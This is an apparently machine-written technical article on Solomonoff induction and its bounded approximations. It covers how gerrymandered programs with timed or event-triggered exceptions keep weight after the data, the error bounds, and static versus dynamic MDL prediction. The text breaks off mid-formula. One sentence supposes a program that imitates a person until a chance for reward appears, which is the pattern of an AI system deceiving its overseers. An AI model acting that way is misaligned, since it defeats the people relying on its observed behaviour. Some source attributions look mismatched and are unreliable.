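# Bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction when many short arbitrary programs fit the data

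## Solomonoff induction and what it guarantees

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue from the part seen so far. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data and averages the forecasts of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. If some program can generate the sequence, the predictor's total error is finite, and the bound on that error depends only on the program's length.

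No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so a real predictor has to use only some of the programs or run them for a limited time. For any finite stretch of data, there are also many "gerrymandered" programs that fit it. These follow the rule that produced the data up to some arbitrary point and then do something else. Whether the guarantees still hold under these conditions depends on how the proofs work. In the ideal case, the proofs are short enough to give almost in full.

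### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose the data are the bit string 0101010101. One program prints 01 forever. Another stores those ten bits, prints them, and then prints zeros forever. A third prints 01 five thousand times and then switches to the binary digits of π. All three reproduce the data but differ in what they print afterwards. Solomonoff induction keeps all three and gives shorter programs more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) connects this approach with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

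A program's length is defined only relative to a particular machine. The usual choice is a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape for intermediate calculations. It reads its input once, from left to right, and cannot erase its output. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes, the machine waits if it needs an input bit that has not arrived yet, so extra input can lengthen the output but not change what is already there.

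A universal machine $U$ is a monotone machine that can simulate every other monotone machine. Its input is a description of some machine $T$ followed by input for $T$, and it prints exactly what $T$ would print on that input. The descriptions must be self-delimiting, meaning that no description is the beginning of another, so that $U$ can detect where the description ends. Many machines are universal, and the choice among them affects every program length discussed below.

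### The universal prior

Now fill the input tape of $U$ with coin flips. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. Any particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs only, those that stop producing $x$ if one removes bits from the end. Without that restriction the formula would count the same program again for every string of junk that someone could append to it. Minimal does not mean shortest, a point that *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes explicitly: a long and clumsy program for $x$ is minimal too, provided that the machine needs all of it.

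Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula by treating all input strings of some large length $L$ as equally likely. A 5-bit program has $2^{L-5}$ extensions to that length, all of which print $x$, so its share of the total is $2^{-5}$. Weighting long strings equally therefore favors short programs, which Rathmanner and Hutter take as a justification of Occam's razor. The argument still assumes a uniform distribution over inputs and a particular machine to read them.

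To predict, one conditions in the ordinary way: the probability that bit $b$ comes after $x$ is $M(b\mid x)=M(xb)/M(x)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that just three minimal programs have output beginning with $x$, one of 5 bits and two of 7 bits. Then $M(x)=\tfrac{1}{32}+\tfrac{1}{128}+\tfrac{1}{128}=\tfrac{6}{128}$. If the 5-bit program and one 7-bit program go on to print 1 while the remaining one prints 0, and none of them reads further input, then $M(1\mid x)=\tfrac{5}{6}$. (In reality infinitely many programs contribute.)

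The length of the shortest program for an object has its own name, Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, since "print 9 a thousand times" is a complete description. A typical random number of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. Moving to another universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Strictly, $K(x)$ concerns programs that print $x$ and halt; for the opening of a longer sequence the right quantity is monotone complexity, $Km(x)$, the length of the shortest program whose output merely begins with $x$. That shortest program is one term of the sum above, and therefore

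$$M(x)\ge 2^{-Km(x)}.$$

### Probability that goes missing

$M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then either halt or run forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards $M(x)$ but towards neither continuation. If the 7-bit program in the example that prints 0 after $x$ printed nothing more instead, $M(1\mid x)$ would still be $\tfrac{5}{6}$, but $M(0\mid x)$ would be zero and the remaining $\tfrac{1}{6}$ would belong to no outcome. A function whose values for the continuations can add up to less than its value for $x$ is called a semimeasure.

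Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the missing fraction after $n$ bits is at least $c\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$ for some positive constant $c$, so it is never zero. Their proof takes any program that prints the $n$-bit string $x$ and puts a short wrapper in front of it, which encodes $n$ and makes the program stop once it has printed $n$ bits. Each wrapped program is longer than the original by $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, so together the wrapped programs contribute at least a fraction $c\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$ of $M(x)$.

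Solomonoff rescaled the two probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, keeping the ratio between them the same. Rescaling can only raise the probabilities, so the guarantees below still hold. A more thorough fix would exclude every program with finite output, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that for some universal machines no algorithm can approximate the resulting prior, even with unlimited time. For most purposes it is simpler to leave the prior as it is and count the missing probability as error.

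### An average over computable distributions

Every program here is deterministic, and yet $M$ copes with data that involve chance. The reason is visible once one groups the programs by the machine they describe. Each program that makes $U$ print anything starts with the code for some machine $T_i$, say of $\ell_i$ bits, and continues with input for $T_i$. Wood and colleagues collect the terms that share a code:

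$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\lambda_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed with coin flips, produces output beginning with $x$. This is a Bayesian mixture, with $2^{-\ell_i}$ as the prior weight of hypothesis $\lambda_i$. As data come in, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and the prediction is the average under the new weights.

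If a machine copies its input to its output and the input is coin flips, it outputs every string of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$, so it represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. When the data are also coin flips, the programs that carry the weight contain the data verbatim, and their continuations cover every possibility. Together, these programs give each value of the next bit probability one half.

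The hypotheses $\lambda_i$ include every computable probability distribution, plus some semimeasures that an algorithm can only approximate from below. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that no algorithm can list the computable distributions and nothing else. Leonid Levin solved this problem by adding the semimeasures, which enlarge the class slightly and make it possible to list.

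Many texts write the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for each hypothesis $\nu$, which gives the same function up to a constant factor. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, points out that the same mixture can be split into hypotheses in several ways. For example, if $\nu$ is the equal-weight average of $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, then putting a third of the weight on each of the three gives exactly the same predictions as putting half on $\nu_0$ and half on $\nu_1$. "The probability of the true hypothesis" therefore depends partly on how the mixture is split, even though the forecasts of $M$ are well defined.

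### The total error bound

Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits prints the infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$, and let $x_{1:n}$ be the first $n$ bits of that sequence. For every $n$, the program (or an initial piece of it) contributes a term of at least $2^{-\ell}$ to the sum, so the probability of the data so far, $M(x_{1:n})$, is at least $2^{-\ell}$.

It is also the product of all the predictions made along the way, $M(x_1)\cdot M(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots M(x_n\mid x_{<n})$, with $x_{<n}$ for the bits before the $n$th. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

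$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln M(x_t\mid x_{<t})=-\ln M(x_{1:n})\le \ell\ln 2 .$$

For any probability $a$ above zero, $1-a\le-\ln a$. Hence, letting $n$ grow without limit,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\le \ell\ln 2 .$$

Each term on the left is the probability that $M$ did not assign to the bit that occurred, which is the probability it assigned to the wrong bit plus any it assigned to neither. The bound is tightest for the shortest program, so the total error over all time is at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) times the complexity of the sequence. This infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite, so its terms go to zero, and the probability $M$ assigns to the correct next bit converges to 1.

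Very little of this depends on $M$ being universal. Hutter states the same result for any mixture over a countable set of hypotheses, where the total error is at most $\ln(1/w)$ if the true sequence has prior weight $w$. The bound requires only one correct hypothesis in the mixture, since that hypothesis is never eliminated.

Suppose the shortest program has 100 bits. The total error is then at most 69.3. One can say more by going back to the product, which never falls below $2^{-100}$. Every bit to which $M$ gave probability one half or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most 100 such bits in the whole infinite sequence. The same sum for other thresholds gives:

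| Probability that M gave to the bit that came | Most times this can ever happen |
|---|---|
| 0.99 or less | 6,896 |
| 0.9 or less | 657 |
| 0.5 or less | 100 |
| 0.001 or less | 10 |

The rows share a single budget, so ten predictions at one in a thousand leave room for almost no other mistakes.

The bound limits the total prediction error but not when the errors occur. A fairly short program can specify an enormous number, so it can print zeros for the first $10^{100}$ steps and then start on the digits of π. Until the switch, the data are indistinguishable from an endless sequence of zeros, and a good predictor will put nearly all its probability on another zero. It then makes large errors at the switch, which the bound allows just as it allows early ones. An observer cannot work out how much more error the bound allows, because that would require knowing the length of the program behind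 the whole sequence. In Hutter's words, total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance". Rathmanner and Hutter add that the error at step $t$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but the exceptional steps can fall anywhere.

Hutter partly remedies this with a bound on the errors still to come after $n$ observations. It replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given the data already seen, plus $K(n)$. In his example, a picture that takes a million bits to describe is shown over and over. The total bound allows something under a million errors, while the newer bound allows only a constant number once the picture has appeared. This helps when the data have already revealed the source, but not with a switch at step $10^{100}$, because the earlier zeros carry no information about it.

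### Sequences that involve chance

If the data come from a computable probability distribution $\mu$, nobody can ask for the right bit every time. The sensible standard is to forecast about as well as someone who knows $\mu$. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 says that $M$ meets it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\sum_{a}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\le K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1).$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible next symbols, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over data drawn from $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$, and $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the machine. The proof follows the deterministic one. Up to a constant factor, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, so the expected logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$. This expected logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is a sum of non-negative terms, one per step,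 and each term is at least as large as the squared differences at that step.

Because the errors are squared, this bound limits small errors less tightly. A forecast for a binary event that is off by 0.01 adds only 0.0002 to the sum. For a $\mu$ of 100 bits, ignoring the constant, the bound therefore allows roughly 350,000 such forecasts, compared with 6,896 in the deterministic case.

The result extends to decisions made on the strength of the forecasts. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, and compare someone who acts on a mixture with someone who acts on $\mu$. Hutter proved that the square roots of their expected total losses differ by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$, with $w$ the prior weight of $\mu$. For $w=2^{-100}$ that is about 11.8. An informed predictor who loses 10,000 would then have a rival who loses at most about 12,500, and at a loss of a million the excess is down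 to some 2.4 per cent. (All this assumes that the sequence goes its own way whatever the predictor does.)

Hutter also weakens the condition that $\mu$ be computable. For any source, the expected log-loss of $M$ exceeds that of any computable mixture predictor by at most a constant, the complexity of that predictor times $\ln 2$. So $M$ is useful even when no program generates the data, provided that some program predicts the data reasonably well.

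### Why it cannot be computed, and what can be done instead

Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no algorithm computes $M$. If one did, a program could use it to build a sequence $z$ whose next bit is 0 if $M$ gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each bit of $z$ then gets probability at most one half, so $M(z_{1:t})\le 2^{-t}$, which goes to zero. But a program of some fixed length prints $z$, so $M(z_{1:t})$ must also stay above some positive constant, which is a contradiction. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) accordingly treats incomputability as a requirement for bounded errors rather than a defect of the theory.

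An algorithm can still approximate $M(x)$ from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and whenever some program $p$ finishes printing $x$, it adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total, without counting extensions of $p$ again. The total never decreases, and it approaches $M(x)$. We can't tell how close it is at any given moment, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in a loop or may be about to print $x$. Functions that an algorithm can approach in this way are called lower semicomputable.

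Predictions are harder to approximate, because $M(b\mid x)$ is a ratio of two quantities whose estimates are both still rising. In the example with three programs of 5, 7 and 7 bits, if the 7-bit program that continues with 0 finishes first, the estimated probability of 0 starts at 1. It drops to $\tfrac15$ when the 5-bit program finishes and to $\tfrac16$ after the last one. If there is also a very slow 3-bit program that continues with 0, the estimate jumps to $\tfrac{17}{22}$ when that program finally prints. Leike and Hutter proved that the conditional probabilities of $M$ are limit computable but not lower semicomputable, so the estimates eventually converge but can move in either direction on the way. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this against the common defence that $M$ is an ideal which practical methods approach step by step. More computing time may well make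 a forecast worse, even though the forecast converges to the right value in the limit.

A computation that must finish by a deadline can include only part of the sum. One option is to keep only a few programs, or just one, as minimum description length methods do. Another is to cap program length. This usually requires a limit on running time as well, because some programs under the cap never print anything and no algorithm can identify all of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives slow programs less weight instead of cutting them off. A third option is to sample by feeding the machine random bits and keeping the runs whose output begins with the data. Each attempt succeeds with probability $M(x)$ if runs have no time limit, so data with $M(x)=2^{-100}$ need about $2^{100}$ attempts per success. In practice, each run also needs a time limit.

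The proof of the total error bound also works for a truncated mixture, as long as the mixture keeps some program for the true sequence with a weight $w$ above zero and enough running time to print each bit before the prediction is due. The total error is then at most $\ln(1/w)$, as before. If truncation removes every such program, the probability of the data no longer has a lower bound above zero, and the proof fails at its first step.

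## How much weight arbitrary programs keep after the data

A mixture that contains a correct program for the data also contains many programs with arbitrary exceptions, such as the one above that prints 01 five thousand times and then prints the digits of π. Until such a program reaches its exception, no observation counts against it, so only the prior can keep its weight small.

Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1955 as his "new riddle of induction". As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents it, the green emeralds people have seen equally support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that emeralds are green until the start of 2030 and blue from then on. Goodman argued that which hypothesis Occam's razor favors depends on the vocabulary. In English, thePsecond hypothesis is longer because it needs a date. But in a language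 with the word "grue" for green until 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse, "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis, and the hypothesis that all emeralds are green needs a date.

In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine affects which hypotheses count as simple, as the choice of vocabulary does in the grue riddle. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that on some machines the grue-like program is the shorter one. On an ordinary machine an exception takes extra bits, but the riddle remains because a longer program still has some weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems on which Solomonoff's theory needs more detailed work.

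Convergence theorems alone do not show how much weight arbitrary programs keep after the data. *Law without law* (2017) has a theorem that a computable regularity which has held for long enough will very probably continue to hold. But the theorem applies both to a simple regularity and to a flipped version, a test that agrees with the regularity until the record reaches a huge length $N$ and gives the opposite answer afterwards. The paper resolves this apparent conflict by noting that the theorem is only asymptotic. That is correct, but it does not help an observer whose record is shorter than $N$, who needs to know how much weight the flipped version has.

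### Exceptions, switches and stored data

Scorzato (2025) argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that handling grue alone does not solve Goodman's riddle. Programs can also be arbitrary in several ways, and data affect them differently depending on the way.

The timed exception is the closest analogue of grue. It makes the same predictions as the rule before a chosen step $t$, then predicts the opposite bit, either at that step only or from then on.

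A program can also follow the rule until some event occurs, such as the first run of seven zeros, and then change its behavior. In a deterministic sequence the event occurs at a definite step, so the program is a timed exception that specifies that step indirectly. This can take few bits even when the step number is very large, as with "the first place where π has twelve 7s in a row". If the data involve chance, or depend on what somebody does, the event may come early, late or never. Until the event occurs, the program makes the same forecasts as the rule, however long the record grows. A program that imitates a person until some opportunity for reward appears has this form.

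Other programs store the data verbatim, print them, and then run the universal machine on the rest of the input tape. Their combined forecast for the next bit is the one $M$ gives for the first bit of a sequence. Each bit of data adds one bit to their length, so they steadily lose weight relative to a short rule that fits the data. After 1,000 bits generated by a 100-bit rule, a verbatim program is at least 900 bits longer than the rule and has at most $2^{-900}$ of its weight.

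Hutter uses this penalty to answer a worry about hypotheses that someone invents after seeing the evidence. A hypothesis that contains the evidence is at least about as complex as the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of ancient astronomers who kept the earth at the center and added epicycles until the orbits fitted. But the penalty is only as large as the complexity of the data. "Print a million ones, then start afresh" takes few more bits than a description of the number 1,000,000, so it is in effect a timed exception.

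### What an exception costs

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes the mixture as a pool of predictors whose weights change after every observation. If two predictors have given the same probability to every bit so far, Bayesian updating has multiplied both weights by the same factors, so their ratio is the same as in the prior. A gerrymandered variant of the rule that is $k$ bits longer and has agreed with it throughout therefore has $2^{-k}$ of the rule's weight, however many observations there have been. When the data eliminate other programs, both weights rise by the same factor.

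Hutter's proof of a lower bound on the error of $M$ shows how to build such variants. Take any program $p$ that prints the data, and put in front of it a fixed piece of code $q$ and the shortest self-delimiting description of a number $n$. The new program runs $p$ until it has printed $n-1$ bits, then prints the wrong bit and stops. (With a slightly different $q$ it could go back to the rule instead, or do anything else.) The extra length is

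$$k=\ell(q)+K(n).$$

If $q$ takes 40 bits and the step number $n$ takes 20, the variant keeps at least $2^{-60}$ of the original's weight. It keeps more if the machine allows a shorter encoding of the same exception. If an event triggers the switch, the variant contains a description of that event instead of $n$.

### A zero after a million ones

Now let the data be $n$ ones in a row, written $1^n$. $M$ gives a zero next the probability $M(1^n0)/M(1^n)$. The denominator is the total weight of all minimal programs that print $n$ ones. For each of these programs, the numerator includes a variant that prints a zero next and has $2^{-k}$ times the weight, where $k$ is $K(n)$ plus a constant. The ratio is therefore at least $2^{-k}$.

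In the opposite direction, any program that prints $n$ ones and then a zero can be used to compute $n$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, do this by running the program alongside one that prints ones forever and counting the bits before the two outputs differ. So no program for $1^n0$ can be shorter than $K(n)$ by more than a constant.

That limits the weight of the shortest such program, but infinitely many programs print $1^n0$, and their total might be much larger. Hutter's proof rules this out. An output can have its first zero in only one place, so the probabilities $M(0), M(10), M(110),\ldots$ add up to at most one. An algorithm can also approximate each of them from below. Any list of probabilities with these two properties yields a self-delimiting code in which $n$ takes about $-\log_2 M(1^n0)$ bits. $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest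 description on a universal machine, so it exceeds that figure by at most a constant. Hence $M(1^n0)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Dividing by $M(1^n)$, which never falls below some fixed positive number, changes only the constant. Together the two halves give

$$c\,2^{-K(n)}\;\le\; M(0\mid 1^n)\;\le\; C\,2^{-K(n)}$$

for positive constants $c$ and $C$ that do not depend on $n$.

Hutter proves a similar pair of bounds for other sequences, but the upper bound includes a factor of $2^{2Km(x_{1:n})}$, which is $2^{200}$ for a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits. Ignoring the remaining constants, the upper bound for such a sequence exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, for every $n$ below roughly $10^{55}$. The upper bound is informative mainly for very simple sequences, such as the string of ones.

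$K(n)$ does not rise smoothly with $n$. Most numbers near a million take twenty bits for their binary digits and a few more to mark where the description ends, but 1,000,000 has a much shorter description. As Rathmanner and Hutter observe, $M$ therefore gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are very small. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000,000 takes 15 bits to describe and 982,093 takes 25. Then a zero is about a thousand times more likely after 1,000,000 ones, up to a constant factor.

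Hutter thinks these peaks are less absurd than they look. People expected software failures on the first day of 2000, eclipses fall on dates that a formula can predict, and the cells of an early embryo double in number. He concedes that nothing special happens on most simple dates. Both papers add that an observer is usually unsure how many ravens or sunrises there have been, and averaging over the possible counts flattens the peaks, but this doesn't apply to a predictor with an exact log of its own data.

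### The chance of a break some day

For most $n$, $2^{-K(n)}$ is at most $1/n$. A much older rule shows that a forecast this good for the next bit does not settle what to expect of the bits after it.

After $n$ ones, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next bit is also a one. The rule follows from treating the bits as independent draws with an unknown frequency of ones, where every frequency is equally likely beforehand. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that the sun would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. Hutter shows that the same rule gives $k$ further sunrises a probability of $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, so the sun has about an even chance of failing to rise at some point in the next 5,000 years. The probability that it rises every day forever is zero, however many sunrises have been observed.

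Hutter repairs this by moving half of the prior onto the hypothesis that the frequency is exactly one. The chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow, already less than one in a million under the old prior, falls to $1/(n+2)^2$, or about one in three trillion. The probability that it never fails to rise goes from zero to $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is almost one.

$M$ avoids Laplace's problem, since its probability that the ones continue forever does tend to 1. The next-step probabilities also have a finite sum. Self-delimiting descriptions satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_n 2^{-K(n)}\le 1$, and the total error bound leads to the same conclusion. What remains slow is the decline in the weight of all the exceptions still to come. Leike and Hutter show that after $t$ observations this weight is at least of order $2^{-m(t)}$, with

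$$m(t)=\min_{n\ge t}K(n),$$

the complexity of the simplest number that is not yet in the past. Some exception is due at that number, and nothing in the data has touched it. The number $10^{100}$ has a very short description, and $10^{10^{100}}$ needs only a few bits more. A trillion ones have no effect on exceptions at either place.

The function $m$ grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Let $f$ be such a function. A program can find the first step at which $f$ passes one million by computing $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on, so a description of that step needs only the code for $f$, the number one million and a few instructions. If the description takes 200 bits, $m$ is at most 200 at every step up to that one, where $f$ is already past a million. So the weight on "there will be an exception some day" goes to zero, but more slowly than any computable rate.

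*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that if each term $2^{-K(n)}$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{K(n)}$, the sum becomes infinite no matter how late it starts. This is another sign of how much of the original sum comes from large $n$.

An observation that agrees with a rule can raise the share of its exceptions. In an example from Leike and Hutter, half of the prior is on a world whose objects are all neither black nor ravens. A quarter is on a world of black ravens, and almost a quarter is on a world with one black raven followed by ravens of other colors forever. "All ravens are black" starts at 75 per cent. Seeing a black raven eliminates the first world and lowers the figure to about 50 per cent. Leike and Hutter prove that on every computable sequence without a non-black raven, the belief that all ravens are black falls infinitely often under $M$, even though it converges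 to 1. With Solomonoff's rescaling, it falls only finitely often.

### A toy case

We can calculate both forecasts exactly in a small example. Suppose a 10-bit rule competes with 1,024 programs of 24 bits each. Each program breaks the rule at a different one of the next 1,024 steps and follows it until then. Of the 14 extra bits, 10 specify the step and 4 encode the instruction to break the rule.

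The rule has weight $2^{-10}$ and the exceptions together have $1{,}024\times 2^{-24}=2^{-14}$, a sixteenth as much. They hold $\tfrac1{17}$ of the posterior, or about 6 per cent. Only one of them is due at the next step, so the chance of a break there is

$$\frac{2^{-24}}{2^{-10}+2^{-14}}=\frac{1}{17{,}408}.$$

If the machine instead codes the same exceptions in 18 bits each, their total weight is $2^{-8}$, four times that of the rule, so they hold 80 per cent of the posterior. The chance of a break at the next step is still only 1 in 1,280. This machine cannot be coding each exception as the rule plus the step where it breaks, because eight extra bits are too few to distinguish 1,024 steps. It must have an 8-bit code for "the rule with one break", a grue-like concept, which is shorter than its 10-bit code for the unbroken rule.

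If the rule is correct, each step that passes removes one exception:

| Steps passed without a break | 24-bit exceptions: share of posterior | 24-bit: chance of a break next | 18-bit exceptions: share of posterior | 18-bit: chance of a break next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1 in 17,408 | 80% | 1 in 1,280 |
| 512 | 3.0% | 1 in 16,896 | 67% | 1 in 768 |
| 1,023 | 0.006% | 1 in 16,385 | 0.4% | 1 in 257 |

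With the 18-bit exceptions, the probability of a break at the next step rises as the rule keeps predicting correctly, because the exceptions that have failed lose their share of the total weight, and the shares of the rule and the remaining exceptions grow. No 18-bit exceptions remain after step 1,024.

This predictor looks accurate when checked one bit at a time. It gives the rule a probability above 0.996 of holding at each step, and the probabilities it gives to breaks add up to 1.6 over all 1,024 steps. But the rule's chance of surviving every step is the product of those 1,024 probabilities, so at the outset the predictor puts it at only 20 per cent. If the rule is correct, this long-run forecast is bad, and the data cannot correct it until the steps have passed.

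The error bounds permit this. Sterkenburg states them in terms of log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. On any sequence, the total log loss of a mixture exceeds that of a given member by at most $-\log_2$ of the member's weight. If the member starts with a posterior weight of 20 per cent, the excess over the whole future is at most 2.3 bits, and the survival forecast of 0.2 incurs exactly that loss. With the 24-bit exceptions, the limit is 0.09 bits.

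If the data come from a computable distribution, the probabilities that $M$ itself gives to all events, including events about the infinite future, converge to the true ones. Rathmanner and Hutter cite a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that implies this. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the lower bound of $2^{-m(t)}$ on later exceptions rules out any computable rate, even for an endless string of ones.

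So far the true sequence has followed the rule, but sometimes it follows the exception. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a sequence of $l$ zeros followed by ones forever. By the argument above, $M$ gives the first one a probability of at most order $2^{-K(l)}$, so the log loss at that step is at least $K(l)$ bits minus a constant.

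This also explains the $K(n)$ term in the bound on future errors after $n$ observations. After the $l$ zeros, the data has length $l$, so the complexity of the source given the data is a small constant. A bound containing only that complexity would allow almost no further error, and the error at the switch would exceed it. By contrast, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, Chernov and colleagues put the typical error after $n$ observations at order $1/\sqrt n$.

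### Do arbitrary programs cancel out?

An informal argument holds that the weight arbitrary programs keep doesn't matter much, because their predictions cancel out. For every program that departs from the rule in one direction, another of about the same length departs in the opposite direction, so the average prediction is the same as the rule's.

In some cases the arbitrary programs' predictions cancel out. Suppose the rule is a fair coin with 98 per cent of the posterior, while "zeros from now on" and "ones from now on" have 1 per cent each. The probability that the next bit is a one is $0.98\times\tfrac12+0.01$, which is exactly one half. The predictions of programs that store the data and then copy random input to the output cancel in the same way.

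The two exceptions balance out when predicting one bit at a time, but not when predicting several together. A fair coin gives a run of 20 identical bits a probability of $2^{-19}$, about one in half a million. The mixture with the two exceptions gives it slightly more than 2 per cent, about ten thousand times as much, because both exceptions make a long run more likely and their effects add.

When the rule fully determines the next bit, the exceptions due at that step do not cancel each other at all. If the rule predicts a one, every exception prints a zero, so they all shift the forecast in the same direction. With a larger alphabet, the exceptions are spread over the wrong symbols, so each wrong symbol stays improbable, but the right symbol loses the same total probability.

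Cancellation also requires the two programs to have about the same length. After a break, "zeros from now on" is shorter than "the digits of π from now on", and nearly every other continuation of similar length takes more bits than either. $M$ therefore favors simple continuations after a break, just as it does before one. The timing of breaks is similarly unbalanced, with peaks at round numbers. A break at step 1,000,000 gets more weight than one at step 982,093, and no opposite group of programs offsets the difference.

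A learner that can hold only some of the programs has a further difficulty because it may hold one member of a pair without the other. Suppose $N$ exceptions with equal weights share a fraction $s$ of the posterior, and each pushes a forecast up or down at random. Their net effect on the forecast is typically about $s/\sqrt N$. If $s$ is 6 per cent, the net effect is about 0.0006 with ten thousand exceptions, 0.006 with a hundred, and 0.06 with one.

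This assumes that chance alone decides which programs the learner holds, but a time limit removes the slow ones. A program that switches to printing zeros may well run faster than one that switches to printing the digits of π. If the limit removes more programs on one side than on the other, the imbalance remains however many programs the learner keeps.

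## Predicting from one program instead of all of them

Averaging over all the programs that fit the data is the computationally demanding part of Solomonoff induction, so most practical learners look for the program or model that scores best and predict from it alone. This removes nearly all the arbitrary programs, but if the best-scoring program is itself arbitrary, there are no others left to offset its errors.

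### Two ways to use the shortest program

Single-program prediction has two main forms, which Poland and Hutter (2004) call static and dynamic in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. A static predictor finds the shortest program whose output begins with the data, keeps it running, and predicts whatever it prints next. A dynamic predictor finds the shortest program for the data followed by a 0 and the shortest program for the data followed by a 1, then predicts the bit with the shorter program.

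Static prediction is the most common form in practice because it needs only one search. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting and forecasting from the trained network alone is roughly static MDL.

### A rule with 1,024 shorter exceptions

Let the true sequence be zeros forever, and suppose that the machine needs 13 bits for the program that prints it. The machine also has 1,024 programs of 12 bits, each of which prints zeros except for a single one. The first puts it at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on up to step 1,024. Each of these programs consists of two fixed bits and a ten-bit step number. (The machine is grue-like, as in the earlier toy case with 18-bit exceptions.)

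A static predictor ranks the 12-bit programs first, but they all tie. Suppose it breaks ties alphabetically. It starts with the program whose exception comes at step 1, predicts a one, and errs. The observed zero eliminates that program, so the predictor moves on to the program whose exception comes at step 2 and errs again. It makes 1,024 errors in a row before it reaches the true program.

The mixture does much better with the same programs. When $m$ exceptions remain, each has twice the weight of the true program, and only one of them is due at the next step. The probability of a wrong bit is therefore $2/(2m+1)$. This starts at about one in a thousand and exceeds one half only at step 1,024, where it is two thirds. So a forecaster who follows the weighted majority errs once. The total probability on wrong bits is

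$$\sum_{m=1}^{1024}\frac{2}{2m+1}\approx 6.9,$$

within the total error bound of $13\ln 2\approx 9.0$.

If the static predictor breaks ties at random, it has probability $1/m$ of picking the exception that is about to fail, and it makes only 7.5 errors on average. Random tie-breaking helps a dynamic predictor much less. Until the last step, each continuation has a 12-bit program, so the dynamic predictor picks either one with equal probability and makes about 512 errors. It compares only the shortest program for each continuation, so it makes no difference that hundreds of programs predict a 0 and only one predicts a 1.

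The example also works without ties. If weights need not be powers of two, each exception can have slightly more weight than the one that fails after it, and the static predictor again errs 1,024 times. The result depends on whether the exceptions have more weight than the true program. If the true program had 11 bits instead of 13, the static predictor would never err, while the mixture's total would only fall from 6.9 to 6.0.

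### Errors of order $2^K$

The shortest program that prints the whole sequence has some length $K$, in bits. The weighted majority makes at most $K$ errors, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. An error by a static predictor may eliminate only the program it was using. That program had at most $K$ bits, since the true program was always available. There are fewer than $2^{K+1}$ such programs, so the static predictor makes fewer than $2^{K+1}$ errors, but this argument gives no tighter bound.

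For dynamic prediction, Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves a bound of the same order. He gives bit $b$ after data $x$ the score

$$m(b\mid x)=2^{-(Km(xb)-Km(x))},$$

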